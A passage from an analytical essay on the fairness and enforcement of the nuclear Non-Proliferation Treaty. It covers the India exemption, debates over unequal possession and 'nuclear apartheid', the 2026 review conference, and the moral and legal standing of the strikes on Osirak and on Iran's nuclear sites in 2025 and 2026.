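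In return, those states got promises of a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, a treaty to stop production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals, along with a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Only the extension was legally binding. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force because some of the required states have not ratified it. They have not produced a treaty on weapons material. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, considers the extension indefinite but conditional. If he is right, the condition is moral, because members have no procedure for reopening the decision.

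### Four grievances

The treaty's promises differ in who checks them and what happens when someone breaks them.

| Promise | Who makes it | Who checks it | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to acquire nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear members | IAEA inspectors | Report to the Security Council, possible sanctions |
| Not to pass nuclear weapons on | The five | No inspectorate | None laid down |
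| To share peaceful technology | All members, mainly those able to supply it | No inspectorate | None laid down |
| To negotiate disarmament | All members, though only the five have recognised arsenals | A review conference every five years | None laid down |

In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald groups the excluded states' grievances into four kinds. Two of these are unequal security and unequal enforcement. Nuclear-armed states can deter attacks on themselves and their allies, while everyone else has to rely on law and the morals of others. Non-nuclear states have often proposed a body to monitor disarmament, but the nuclear powers have firmly rejected it.

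The third grievance is the inspections. They are compulsory for non-nuclear states and voluntary for the five, who open only a tiny fraction of their facilities. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, impose the same ban on every member. Inspections are meant to keep states from getting the bomb, and admittedly they would do little toward that aim in states that already have it. But they are a real burden on the states that must accept them, which worry about the cost and about losing commercial secrets.

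The fourth grievance concerns Article IV. Because enrichment plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, the United States has pressed other countries to give up enriching uranium and buy their fuel abroad. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 never to enrich uranium. Many arms control specialists regard that agreement as a model, but to non-nuclear states it looks, in Tannenwald's image, like the haves pulling up the drawbridge behind them. South Korea, an American ally, resented having to forgo enrichment when Japan did not, and its leading newspaper called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban".

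Tannenwald thinks states can accept unequal rules that have a principled basis, which in this case was that the inequality would be temporary. She mainly objects that a treaty meant to create a disarmed world has become a way to manage the existing order for the nuclear powers' benefit.

### The exemption for India

India never signed the treaty, and its 1974 test led exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates their export controls. The group's members had agreed not to sell nuclear goods to a country outside the treaty unless inspectors had access to all its nuclear facilities. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade anyway. India would separate its civilian and military plants and open only the civilian ones to inspection. The suppliers approved an exemption in September 2008, and India kept its weapons and its freedom to make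 more.

The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, supported the deal because it put more of India's reactors under inspection. India had also never joined the treaty, so it had not broken it. Indian leaders felt that the deal corrected an old injustice, and Tannenwald grants that they had some justification. Pretorius and Sauer call the trade a violation of Article III, but that article requires inspections only of the exported material and what the buyer makes with it, and India accepted those inspections. There is a stronger case that the suppliers broke their own rule.

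American motives included a market for reactor builders and closer ties with a large country on China's border. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. This case comes close to failing the integrity test that Buchanan and Keohane apply to international institutions, because the suppliers suspended a safety rule for a state that their most powerful member wanted as a partner. A defender can reply that India had not sold weapons technology abroad, while Pakistan's chief enrichment scientist had, and that this difference bears on the danger. That reply would be much more convincing if the suppliers had published a standard that any state could meet instead of exempting India by name.

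The exemption also rewarded India for staying out of the treaty. India kept its bombs and got the same access to nuclear trade as Brazil and South Africa, which had given up their nuclear ambitions and joined.

### The case for unequal possession

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, defended the inequality in a 1985 article called "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". When he returned to the argument in the Taipei Times (2005), he suggested that impartial countries could accept unequal possession if the weapons were only for self-defence and their owners took special steps to make their use less likely. The owners would also have to use the weapons to help preserve the independence of all states, not for imperial expansion, and reduce their arsenals as political conditions permitted. He thought the treaty came close to reflecting these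 conditions.

Nye also argues from the risk to third parties, much as Scherz does when discussing authority over states. Neighbours may respond to a new nuclear arsenal by building their own, weapons may go off by accident, and terrorists may steal them. People exposed to these risks without their consent are entitled to object, and Nye thinks it right to press a state like Iran or North Korea to stop developing nuclear weapons.

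This is a better argument than claiming that the five are wiser, and it does not depend on any bargain. It also applies to the five, because a war between the United States and Russia would harm people in Bangladesh and Brazil, who have never consented to that risk either. Nye accepts that the treaty's obligations bind the nuclear powers too, but he would require prompt disarmament only if it made the world more stable. He thinks that is unlikely for now because of cheating by undemocratic states. The five therefore have a duty to disarm, but they largely judge for themselves when they must do it.

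The nuclear states also meet Nye's conditions less well than when he set them out. Russia has made nuclear threats while trying to conquer Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with preserving the independence of all states. China is enlarging its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired. These changes weaken the moral case for unequal possession by Nye's own standard, though further proliferation is no less dangerous.

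Christopher Ford, a former senior American non-proliferation official, rejects the idea that the inequality needs this kind of justification. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, he observes that states have always tried to keep military inventions to themselves. The Byzantines guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an early incendiary weapon, and their rivals presumably wanted it without complaining that the secrecy was unfair. Ford thinks that the moral complaint is a modern oddity and that nuclear weapons are the case least suited to it, because no earlier weapon could have destroyed humanity. He writes that if an unfair arrangement prevents that, "non-catastrophe entirely trumps accusations of 'unfairness'".

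He adds that critics contradict themselves when they say nuclear weapons are so valuable that lacking them is unjust, but also so useless that their owners could safely give them up. These claims conflict less than he supposes, because a weapon can be worth having while a rival has it and lose that value once both sides have given it up.

Ford is surely right that fairness is no reason to give more states the bomb. If nine arsenals endanger everyone, thirty would probably be worse, however evenly spread. But he treats the danger as separate from the fairness of the rules. If states that resent the treaty help less with inspections and sanctions, unfairness makes catastrophe more likely, and Ford's own priority is then a reason to make the rules fairer. He allows that resentment may affect diplomacy, but does not pursue the point. His argument would also justify any stable distribution of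 nuclear weapons, including one that left out the United States, though an American official would probably find that version less persuasive.

### The charge of nuclear apartheid

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister and soon afterwards its foreign minister, made the best-known case against the treaty in "Against Nuclear Apartheid" (1998), published a few months after India's second round of nuclear tests. He argued for equal security, meaning that either every state disarms or India may defend itself with the same weapons as the five. He saw no reason why weapons that made the five safer should be dangerous in Indian hands. India bordered a nuclear-armed China and a hostile Pakistan, and no ally's nuclear weapons protected it. Singh thought India had gained nothing from decades of restraint.

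Hamidi traces the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to the treaty negotiations in the 1960s and argues that states have used it strategically, without really wanting equality. India was ready to accept a privilege that Pakistan could not have, which fits this reading. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA even called a plan for an international bank of reactor fuel "nuclear apartheid". But insincere speakers can still make sound arguments, and Tannenwald points out that many states with no interest in nuclear weapons make the same complaint.

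Bass (2020) gives the fullest reply in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*. The underlying idea is that if some countries have the bomb, others may have it too. Bass calls this the argument from consistency and thinks it fails for five reasons. First, one person's wrongdoing does not entitle others to do wrong. Second, decent societies restrict dangerous things, such as flamethrowers, and ask anyone who has them to act responsibly. Third, the rule against murder still holds after someone commits murder. Fourth, a country may be worse off with nuclear weapons, in which case it loses little by being denied them. Fifth, the right answer to a racist or hypocritical world order is fairer treatment by the powerful countries, since more bombs will not lift anyone out of poverty.

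Bass also shows that taking consistency seriously can lead a government to offer other states help in getting the bomb. In 1965 China, which had recently acquired nuclear weapons, proposed to help Indonesia get them too, and Mao told an Indonesian delegation that two big countries wanted a nuclear monopoly.

These replies defeat the claim that India gained a right to the bomb because America had one. They are weaker against the complaint about who makes the rules. Californians elect the legislature that regulates their flamethrowers, and it does not exempt people who bought one early. Bass allows that people may object to a law that is arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, and the treaty's cut-off date of January 1967 arguably makes it one.

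Bass examines five other arguments for getting the bomb. He says national glory is no reason to endanger the rest of humanity. Democracies may be more careful about war, but a nuclear crisis leaves no time for a parliament to debate, so in any system the decision falls to one person or a few. The claim that nuclear weapons keep the peace depends on odds that nobody knows. Bass suggests that some people might accept a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war to avoid a 99 per cent chance of conventional attack, but that no sensible person would accept a 50 per cent chance of the first to avoid a 50 per cent chance of the second. He leaves open whether a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war would be acceptable to avoid a 60 per cent chance of conventional attack.

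He considers self-defence and supreme emergency the strongest arguments. A supreme emergency, a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is an imminent threat of defeat by an enemy as terrible as Nazi Germany. From these arguments he builds a deliberately strict standard, under which a state could justify getting nuclear weapons only against such a threat and after exhausting other reasonable means. The state would also have to answer to its citizens, avoid using the weapons for blackmail, refuse to help others get them, work for peace and disarm once the emergency was over.

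Bass applies the standard to the existing arsenals and finds that probably none passes. Israel comes closest in terms of the threat it faces, but he thinks it has not done enough to seek a settlement. The United States built nuclear weapons to counter Hitler and kept them to counter the Soviet Union, and both are gone. To Bass, neither Xi Jinping's China nor Vladimir Putin's Russia seems as serious a threat, though he was writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

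Ukraine is an awkward case for anyone who wants states to disarm. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for Russia's 1994 assurance that it would respect Ukraine's borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Bass concludes that a state which asks others to go without nuclear weapons takes on a duty to help keep them safe, but nobody enforces that duty either.

### Pressure and broken promises

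Unlike the Africans whom the Brussels powers disarmed, the states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Whether that agreement still binds them depends partly on how the five nuclear states obtained it. In law, a treaty is void if one state forces another to sign by threatening an unlawful attack. Diplomatic and economic pressure does not void a treaty, so the 1995 extension remains valid.

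The treaty's 1995 extension is less secure morally than legally. Most agreements between strong and weak states involve some pressure, and if pressure alone voided them, weak states would struggle to make agreements that others could rely on. Consent given under pressure counts for more when the weaker party gets something substantial in return. In 1995 the weaker states got a package of promises. The five nuclear states have not delivered much of it, which strengthens both the complaint that they applied pressure and the complaint that they broke their word.

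Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member may also sometimes suspend or end its obligations if another member commits a material breach, which means rejecting the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Pretorius and Sauer report that the five nuclear states and their critics disagree about whether the five have committed such a breach. The five cite large cuts to their arsenals since the Cold War, while their critics cite the size of the remaining arsenals and the money going into new weapons.

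Even if the critics are right, Brazil made its promise to Argentina as well as to Washington and Moscow, and Argentina has kept its side. A breach by the five gives Brazil a grievance against them, but it is hard to see how it entitles Brazil to frighten its neighbour. If Nye is right about third parties, states had a reason not to spread nuclear weapons before they signed anything, and they would still have that reason if the treaty disappeared. The failure to disarm weakens the nuclear powers' standing to enforce the rule more than it weakens the rule itself.

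Pretorius and Sauer would accept much of this, because they want states to leave the treaty without getting the bomb. They judge legitimacy by three criteria from the political theorist David Beetham: whether a system of power follows its own rules, whether the people under it can justify those rules by beliefs they share, and whether those people express consent. They find that the treaty falls short on all three and conclude that withdrawal can now be legitimate. They imagine a large group of non-nuclear states, all in good standing with the inspectors, leaving together as a form of civil disobedience. They argue that these states help to legitimise the five nuclear states' weapons by staying in the treaty.

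One objection to a mass departure is that other states might leave for worse reasons. North Korea withdrew in 2003, assured the Security Council that it would not make nuclear weapons, and then made them. A mass departure could make the next such withdrawal look more legitimate. Pretorius and Sauer reply that most states would stay non-nuclear and could transfer their inspection agreements to another treaty. They may be right about most states, but the danger comes from the few that would build weapons. Leaving would also abandon Article VI, the only promise to negotiate disarmament that all five nuclear states have made in a binding treaty. Threatening to leave might achieve more than leaving, but so far few governments have been willing to do even that.

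### Whether the treaty works, and whether unfairness matters

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today: the five the treaty allows, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The treaty may have helped keep the number down, but simply comparing members with non-members cannot establish how much, since states that do not want the bomb are more likely to join. Hamidi quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who calls such treaties "effects of nonproliferation, not causes of it". Nye notes that American protection of allies may also have limited the spread.

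Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these effects in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's general willingness to accept such commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for this when comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The method cannot rule out every hidden difference between the two groups, because a government's record on other treaties may not reveal a private wish for a bomb. The finding is still evidence against the view that the treaty has no effect because its members never wanted nuclear weapons.

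The evidence on unfairness is more mixed. Some American conservatives argue that governments make decisions about nuclear weapons based on security and use talk of justice as cover. No state clearly built a bomb mainly because the treaty was unfair, and the treaty has lasted for decades despite the complaints. Tannenwald's better evidence is that non-nuclear states have resisted stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and international control of fuel production, and have shown less concern about Iran and North Korea than the United States would like. A Brazilian delegate explained this by saying that members should avoid adding to the imbalance between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

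Such statements do not prove that unfairness was the cause. Brazil also has its own enrichment industry to protect. Pakistan blocked talks on ending the production of weapons material and blamed the exemption for India, but it also had less of that material than India and an interest in making more. Egypt's walkout from a treaty meeting in 2013 is harder to explain by self-interest alone. Its diplomats were protesting that a promised conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction had not taken place, and walking out did nothing for Egypt's security. On balance, resentment seems to make states less helpful without making many of them want the bomb. That matters because the system relies on nearly two hundred governments to share information, inspect cargo and support sanctions.

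### The ban treaty and the conference of 2026

Many non-nuclear states had failed to persuade the five nuclear states to disarm through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they wrote a new treaty. Norway, Mexico and Austria each held a conference on the effects of a nuclear explosion on people and the environment. The five stayed away from the first two because they expected the effort to fail. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans every member from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2021.

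The new treaty preserves the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which dismayed some anti-nuclear campaigners. Futter and Samuel argue that too few states in Africa, Asia and Latin America would have signed without that right. These countries wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without accepting another restriction on technology they hoped to use.

No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban, so it binds only states that have no such weapons. Its supporters hope it will make possessing nuclear weapons shameful. *The Road to Prohibition* (Egeland, 2017) argues that earlier waves of disarmament meetings and institutions ironically stabilised the inequality, because each one gave excluded states a place to protest and so eased a crisis of legitimacy. Egeland thought the ban might break this cycle because it rejects the legal hierarchy altogether. The American government took the ban seriously enough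 to press countries in 2020 to withdraw their support.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads at the start of 2025, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of them. The large cuts came from decisions by individual governments and from deals between Washington and Moscow. Egeland wrote in 2017 that multilateral negotiations had never directly led to the dismantling of a single warhead.

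Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review it, and for the third time in a row failed to agree on a final document. The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. On its face, the sentence added no new obligation, because Iran and every other non-nuclear member had made that promise when they joined, but Iran was the only one the draft named.

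Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The five disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball describe them working together to remove specific commitments from the draft, which shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut or weakened, including criticism of expanding arsenals, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and text on a successor to the expired American-Russian treaty. The negotiators also removed a statement that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

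The treaty remains in force, and none of its 191 members withdrew because of the failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warned the five nuclear-weapon states against assuming that the others would meet their obligations while the five neglected theirs. The members will hold their next review in 2031.

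## Attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran: who may enforce the rule

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors look for breaches and the Security Council decides what to do about them. The treaty gives no member a right to bomb another's nuclear plants. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 2025 and 2026 Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran. Iraq and Iran were members of the treaty, which Israel has never joined. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

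The attackers used preventive force, which is force meant to stop a danger that is not yet imminent. The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence if it is attacked, or if the Security Council authorises it. Many lawyers think a state may also strike first at an enemy that is about to attack. Far fewer think it may strike to stop a weapon the enemy might build in a few years.

### Osirak, 1981

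On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France was supplying to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel had first tried diplomatic pressure to delay the project, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, and sabotage and assassination, according to HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had some grounds for alarm, because Iraq did not recognise Israel and the reactor ran on highly enriched uranium. Iran was also worried, and had bombed the site in September 1980 without doing much damage.

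Still, Iraq was not close to having a bomb. Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012) summarises a study by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found the reactor poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Even undetected, Iraqi scientists would have needed several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to produce enough for one bomb, and they had not begun to design one. French technicians worked at the site, and IAEA inspectors visited regularly.

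On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel not to repeat it. It recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection. The Council imposed no penalty, and Israel has still not let the agency inspect its reactor at Dimona.

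Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid had mixed effects, though its supporters often credit it with ending Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The attack triggered a secret weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route to a bomb. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* treats this as proof that the raid was counterproductive, which is a slightly stronger conclusion than hers. Without the raid, Saddam Hussein might still have started a weapons programme, with a working reactor to help him. But the programme stopped in 1991 because Iraq was defeated in the war over Kuwait, which Begin could not have counted on.

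### Iran's nuclear programme and the attacks of June 2025

In 2006 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council because it was not cooperating with inspectors who were looking into undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the Council, Germany and the European Union. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It would also accept closer inspection, and in return the other parties would lift sanctions.

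The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the main limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

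On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). American bombers struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iranian officials counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

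Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was breaking the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the 2015 arrangements, any party could make such a complaint, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Iran, Russia and China called the complaint invalid, partly because the United States had abandoned the deal first.

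### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear programme. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. American officials gave several reasons for the war, including stopping Iran from building a nuclear bomb, changing the regime and responding to the killing of thousands of Iranian protesters. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to trade.

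Counts of the dead vary widely. Iran's health ministry reported 3,528 deaths in Iran, while the human rights group Hengaw reported 7,650. Estimates for the whole region, including Lebanon and Yemen, run from about 9,000 to 15,000. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 17 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war. The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships.

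The United States and Israel seriously damaged Iran's nuclear industry by bombing its sites, but inspectors lost track of its highly enriched uranium. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has not told inspectors what happened to it. In the quarter before the IAEA board's meeting in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

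The agency also wants to see an enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Its inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to nearby tunnels, where Iran probably stores enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). The day before the report, Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal with Iran.

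The IAEA's board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) says the referral looked largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

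Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In November he said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media. Western governments reply that the agency sees no technical obstacle to a visit. Safety seems to be only part of Iran's reason for withholding access, since in June a senior diplomat tied access to a final agreement with Washington and an end to all sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026).

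Najafi's complaint is fair about the bombed sites, but it does not cover the whole dispute. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the September vote to a long-running investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency was asking about those traces years before the bombing began.

Iran remains a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its politicians are openly discussing withdrawal. In September 2026 a member of parliament submitted an urgent proposal to leave, arguing that membership now only harmed Iran. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026), another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that senior officials had directed that Iran stay. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. The Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that on 23 November the head of parliament's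 national security committee said it was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decided to leave.

### Whether bombing slows proliferation

Attacks on nuclear sites are rare, so there is little comparative evidence. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it. The cases where governments held back are important because a study of the bombings alone would cover only the programmes that attackers found most threatening or easiest to hit.

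Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that the record does not support the claim that air strikes always work. Limited strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but they may also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. A state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. The strongest example in favour of bombing is Syria, which never built a bomb after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007. But Syria had relied heavily on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years after the strike, so its experience may be a poor guide to a country like Iran, whose engineers can build centrifuges themselves.

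Braut-Hegghammer argued in an article about a possible attack on Iran that the attacker would afterwards be left with only more strikes, containment or regime change, and that all three had gone badly in Iraq. The states that attacked Iran in 2025 were bombing it again within nine months. No one has shown that Iran had a nuclear weapon in late 2026, and it has lost plants that took decades to build. Whether the attacks have delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely depends mainly on what happened to the uranium and what Iran's new leaders want, and outsiders know little about either.

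### Standing

Many critics object to the attackers as well as to the attacks. *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025) describes Israel as trying to preserve its nuclear monopoly by force. A state that has its own arsenal and has refused to join the treaty seems badly placed to punish a member for not fully complying with it. The United States is a member, but it has kept its arsenal and withdrew from the agreement that was limiting Iran's enrichment.

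Standing, in this sense, is a person's entitlement to make or enforce a demand, which is separate from whether the demand is correct. If one drunk driver tells another to get off the road, the second should follow the advice, but it would be odd for the first to take away other drivers' keys.

Israel's defenders can answer that it was protecting itself, and that self-defence requires no standing. A man with an unlicensed gun may still defend himself against someone trying to kill him. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it give up the claim that Israel was enforcing the treaty. They then have to show that an attack on Israel was coming and that nothing milder would have prevented it. At Osirak the danger was years away. The case was stronger in 2025, since Iran had armed Israel's enemies, had twice fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and held a large stock of highly enriched uranium.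 But American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

If states had a right to strike a hostile neighbour's nuclear sites, Iran would have it too. Israel has attacked Iran repeatedly, and Iran could cite the reactor at Dimona. Israel would reply that it does not seek Iran's destruction. The two governments will never agree about that, and a right that depends on each side's opinion of the other's intentions does not restrain either of them.

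The objection from standing seems to me weaker than its popularity suggests.

Ireland has no nuclear weapons and was the first to propose a non-proliferation treaty at the UN, but it would have had no more right than Israel to bomb Osirak, because a clean record does not give a state the authority to do so. An attacker's own arsenal matters more as a reason to distrust its judgment, because a state that gains from a regional nuclear monopoly is likely to overestimate the danger of losing it.

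### Selective enforcement

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and has not been attacked. India and Pakistan built their bombs outside the treaty, and India won an exemption from the rules on nuclear trade. Iran stayed in the treaty and had no bomb, but it lost its supreme leader and its enrichment plants to attacks. If enforcement depends on which governments the powerful states dislike, the rule begins to look like domination in Pettit's sense, because a government cannot protect itself by obeying it.

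Uneven enforcement is not always arbitrary, though. Police cannot stop every speeding car, but the speed limit still applies. An attack on North Korea could lead to artillery fire on Seoul and perhaps a nuclear war, so a government might bomb Iran and spare North Korea even if it were equally concerned about both nuclear programmes. The IAEA's board has also treated similar offences differently for defensible reasons. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. South Korea is an American ally, but it had also enriched very little uranium and cooperated with inspectors, while Iran had hidden a far larger programme for many years.

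The comparison with the police is imperfect because a speeding driver can argue in court that an officer picked on him, and the officer needs a reason that a judge will accept. A state under attack can turn to the Security Council, but the United States can veto any resolution against itself there. Sparing states because they are too risky to attack also gives other states a reason to build a bomb. A government is fairly safe once it has one but in great danger when it is several months short, so a government that feels threatened has reason to finish quickly and in secret. Ardestani's advice to leave the treaty only after getting a weapon follows this logic.

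### Acting when the Security Council will not

The most serious argument for the attacks is that someone had to act. Suppose a hostile government is about to acquire a weapon that could kill a million people, and one permanent member of the Security Council uses its veto to protect that government. It is hard to tell the likely victims that they must wait because the procedure has failed. Bostrom's worry about dangers that develop faster than states can reach agreement also applies here.

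If a nuclear attack would kill a million people, a war that killed between 9,000 and 15,000 would prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused if it lowered the chance of such an attack by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. A defender of the 2026 war might well think it did. But the war may not have lowered the risk at all, since the evidence from Iraq suggests that an attack can start a weapons programme where none existed. Justifying the war this way also requires treating killing people as no worse than failing to prevent others from killing them, which most moral traditions reject.

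The argument also assumes that no authorised body will act, and the attackers did not establish this. In 1981 inspectors were working at Osirak. In June 2025 Israel attacked one day after the board's finding, before the Council could respond, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet that week. Talks were under way again in February 2026. If the Council declines to authorise a war, it has not necessarily failed. Its members may have looked at the evidence and disagreed that war was justified, as most did over Iraq in 2003.

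Waiting also has risks, since enrichment continues during negotiations and attacks can no longer reach a programme once it is deep enough underground, so an absolute ban on preventive force is hard to defend for every imaginable case. A narrow exception might require a finding by inspectors, published evidence, an attempt to get the Security Council's approval, and an independent inquiry afterwards, with compensation if the attacker was wrong. None of the attacks on Iraq or Iran met all of these conditions. Without them, the attacker judges its own case, and any other government may claim the same right.

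### A permanent justification for war

Craig and Ruzicka (2013) argue in *The Nonproliferation Complex* that the non-proliferation system itself produces such wars. The "complex" is their term for the agencies, think tanks, campaign groups and academic programmes that work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, often with money from Western governments and foundations. In their account, these organisations stopped pressing the great powers to disarm and concentrated on smaller states, which suited their funders.

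Their argument about war starts from the treaty's permission for peaceful nuclear technology. Because the same equipment can serve a weapons programme, a state's lawful activity can always look suspicious. If everyone also accepts war as a legitimate last resort for stopping proliferation, a powerful state that wants a war will always have a respectable reason for one. They call this a permanent casus belli, or justification for war. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They accept that its architects had other motives, and see a sign of this in how few people in Washington or London demanded serious action when North Korea actually got the bomb. But non-proliferation gave those architects an argument that few could dispute, and few prominent experts in the field openly opposed the war.

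Craig and Ruzicka argue that force remains the ultimate means of stopping a determined state, whatever the policy is called. This is their answer to anyone who sees the Iraq war as an aberration, the work of an unusual American administration after the attacks of September 2001. It is also their answer to the many specialists who separate non-proliferation, which relies on diplomacy, from counterproliferation, which relies on force. The political theorist Anthony Burke thinks that preventive wars undermine the non-proliferation regime, but Craig and Ruzicka think the regime is well suited to justifying them.

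Considerable evidence supports Burke. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, which was among the best arguments against the invasion. In Iran, non-proliferation diplomats negotiated the 2015 agreement, which removed much of the case for war while it held. Inspectors lost most of their access because of the bombing that followed its collapse. A justification that is always available also does not explain why states seldom use it. South Africa and Libya gave up weapons programmes without anyone bombing their nuclear sites.

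Libya's example also supports Craig and Ruzicka's argument that wars against proliferation encourage more of it. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air strikes. North Korea's rulers kept theirs and are still in power. Craig and Ruzicka think any government considering a bomb will notice the difference. They wrote in 2013 that another war like the one in Iraq was bound to occur as long as people accepted force as a legitimate last resort. In November 2026, with Iran's enriched uranium still missing, Trump told reporters he would bomb Iran again "because long term, it's the only answer".

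## Civilian goods withheld from Iraq, 1990 to 2003

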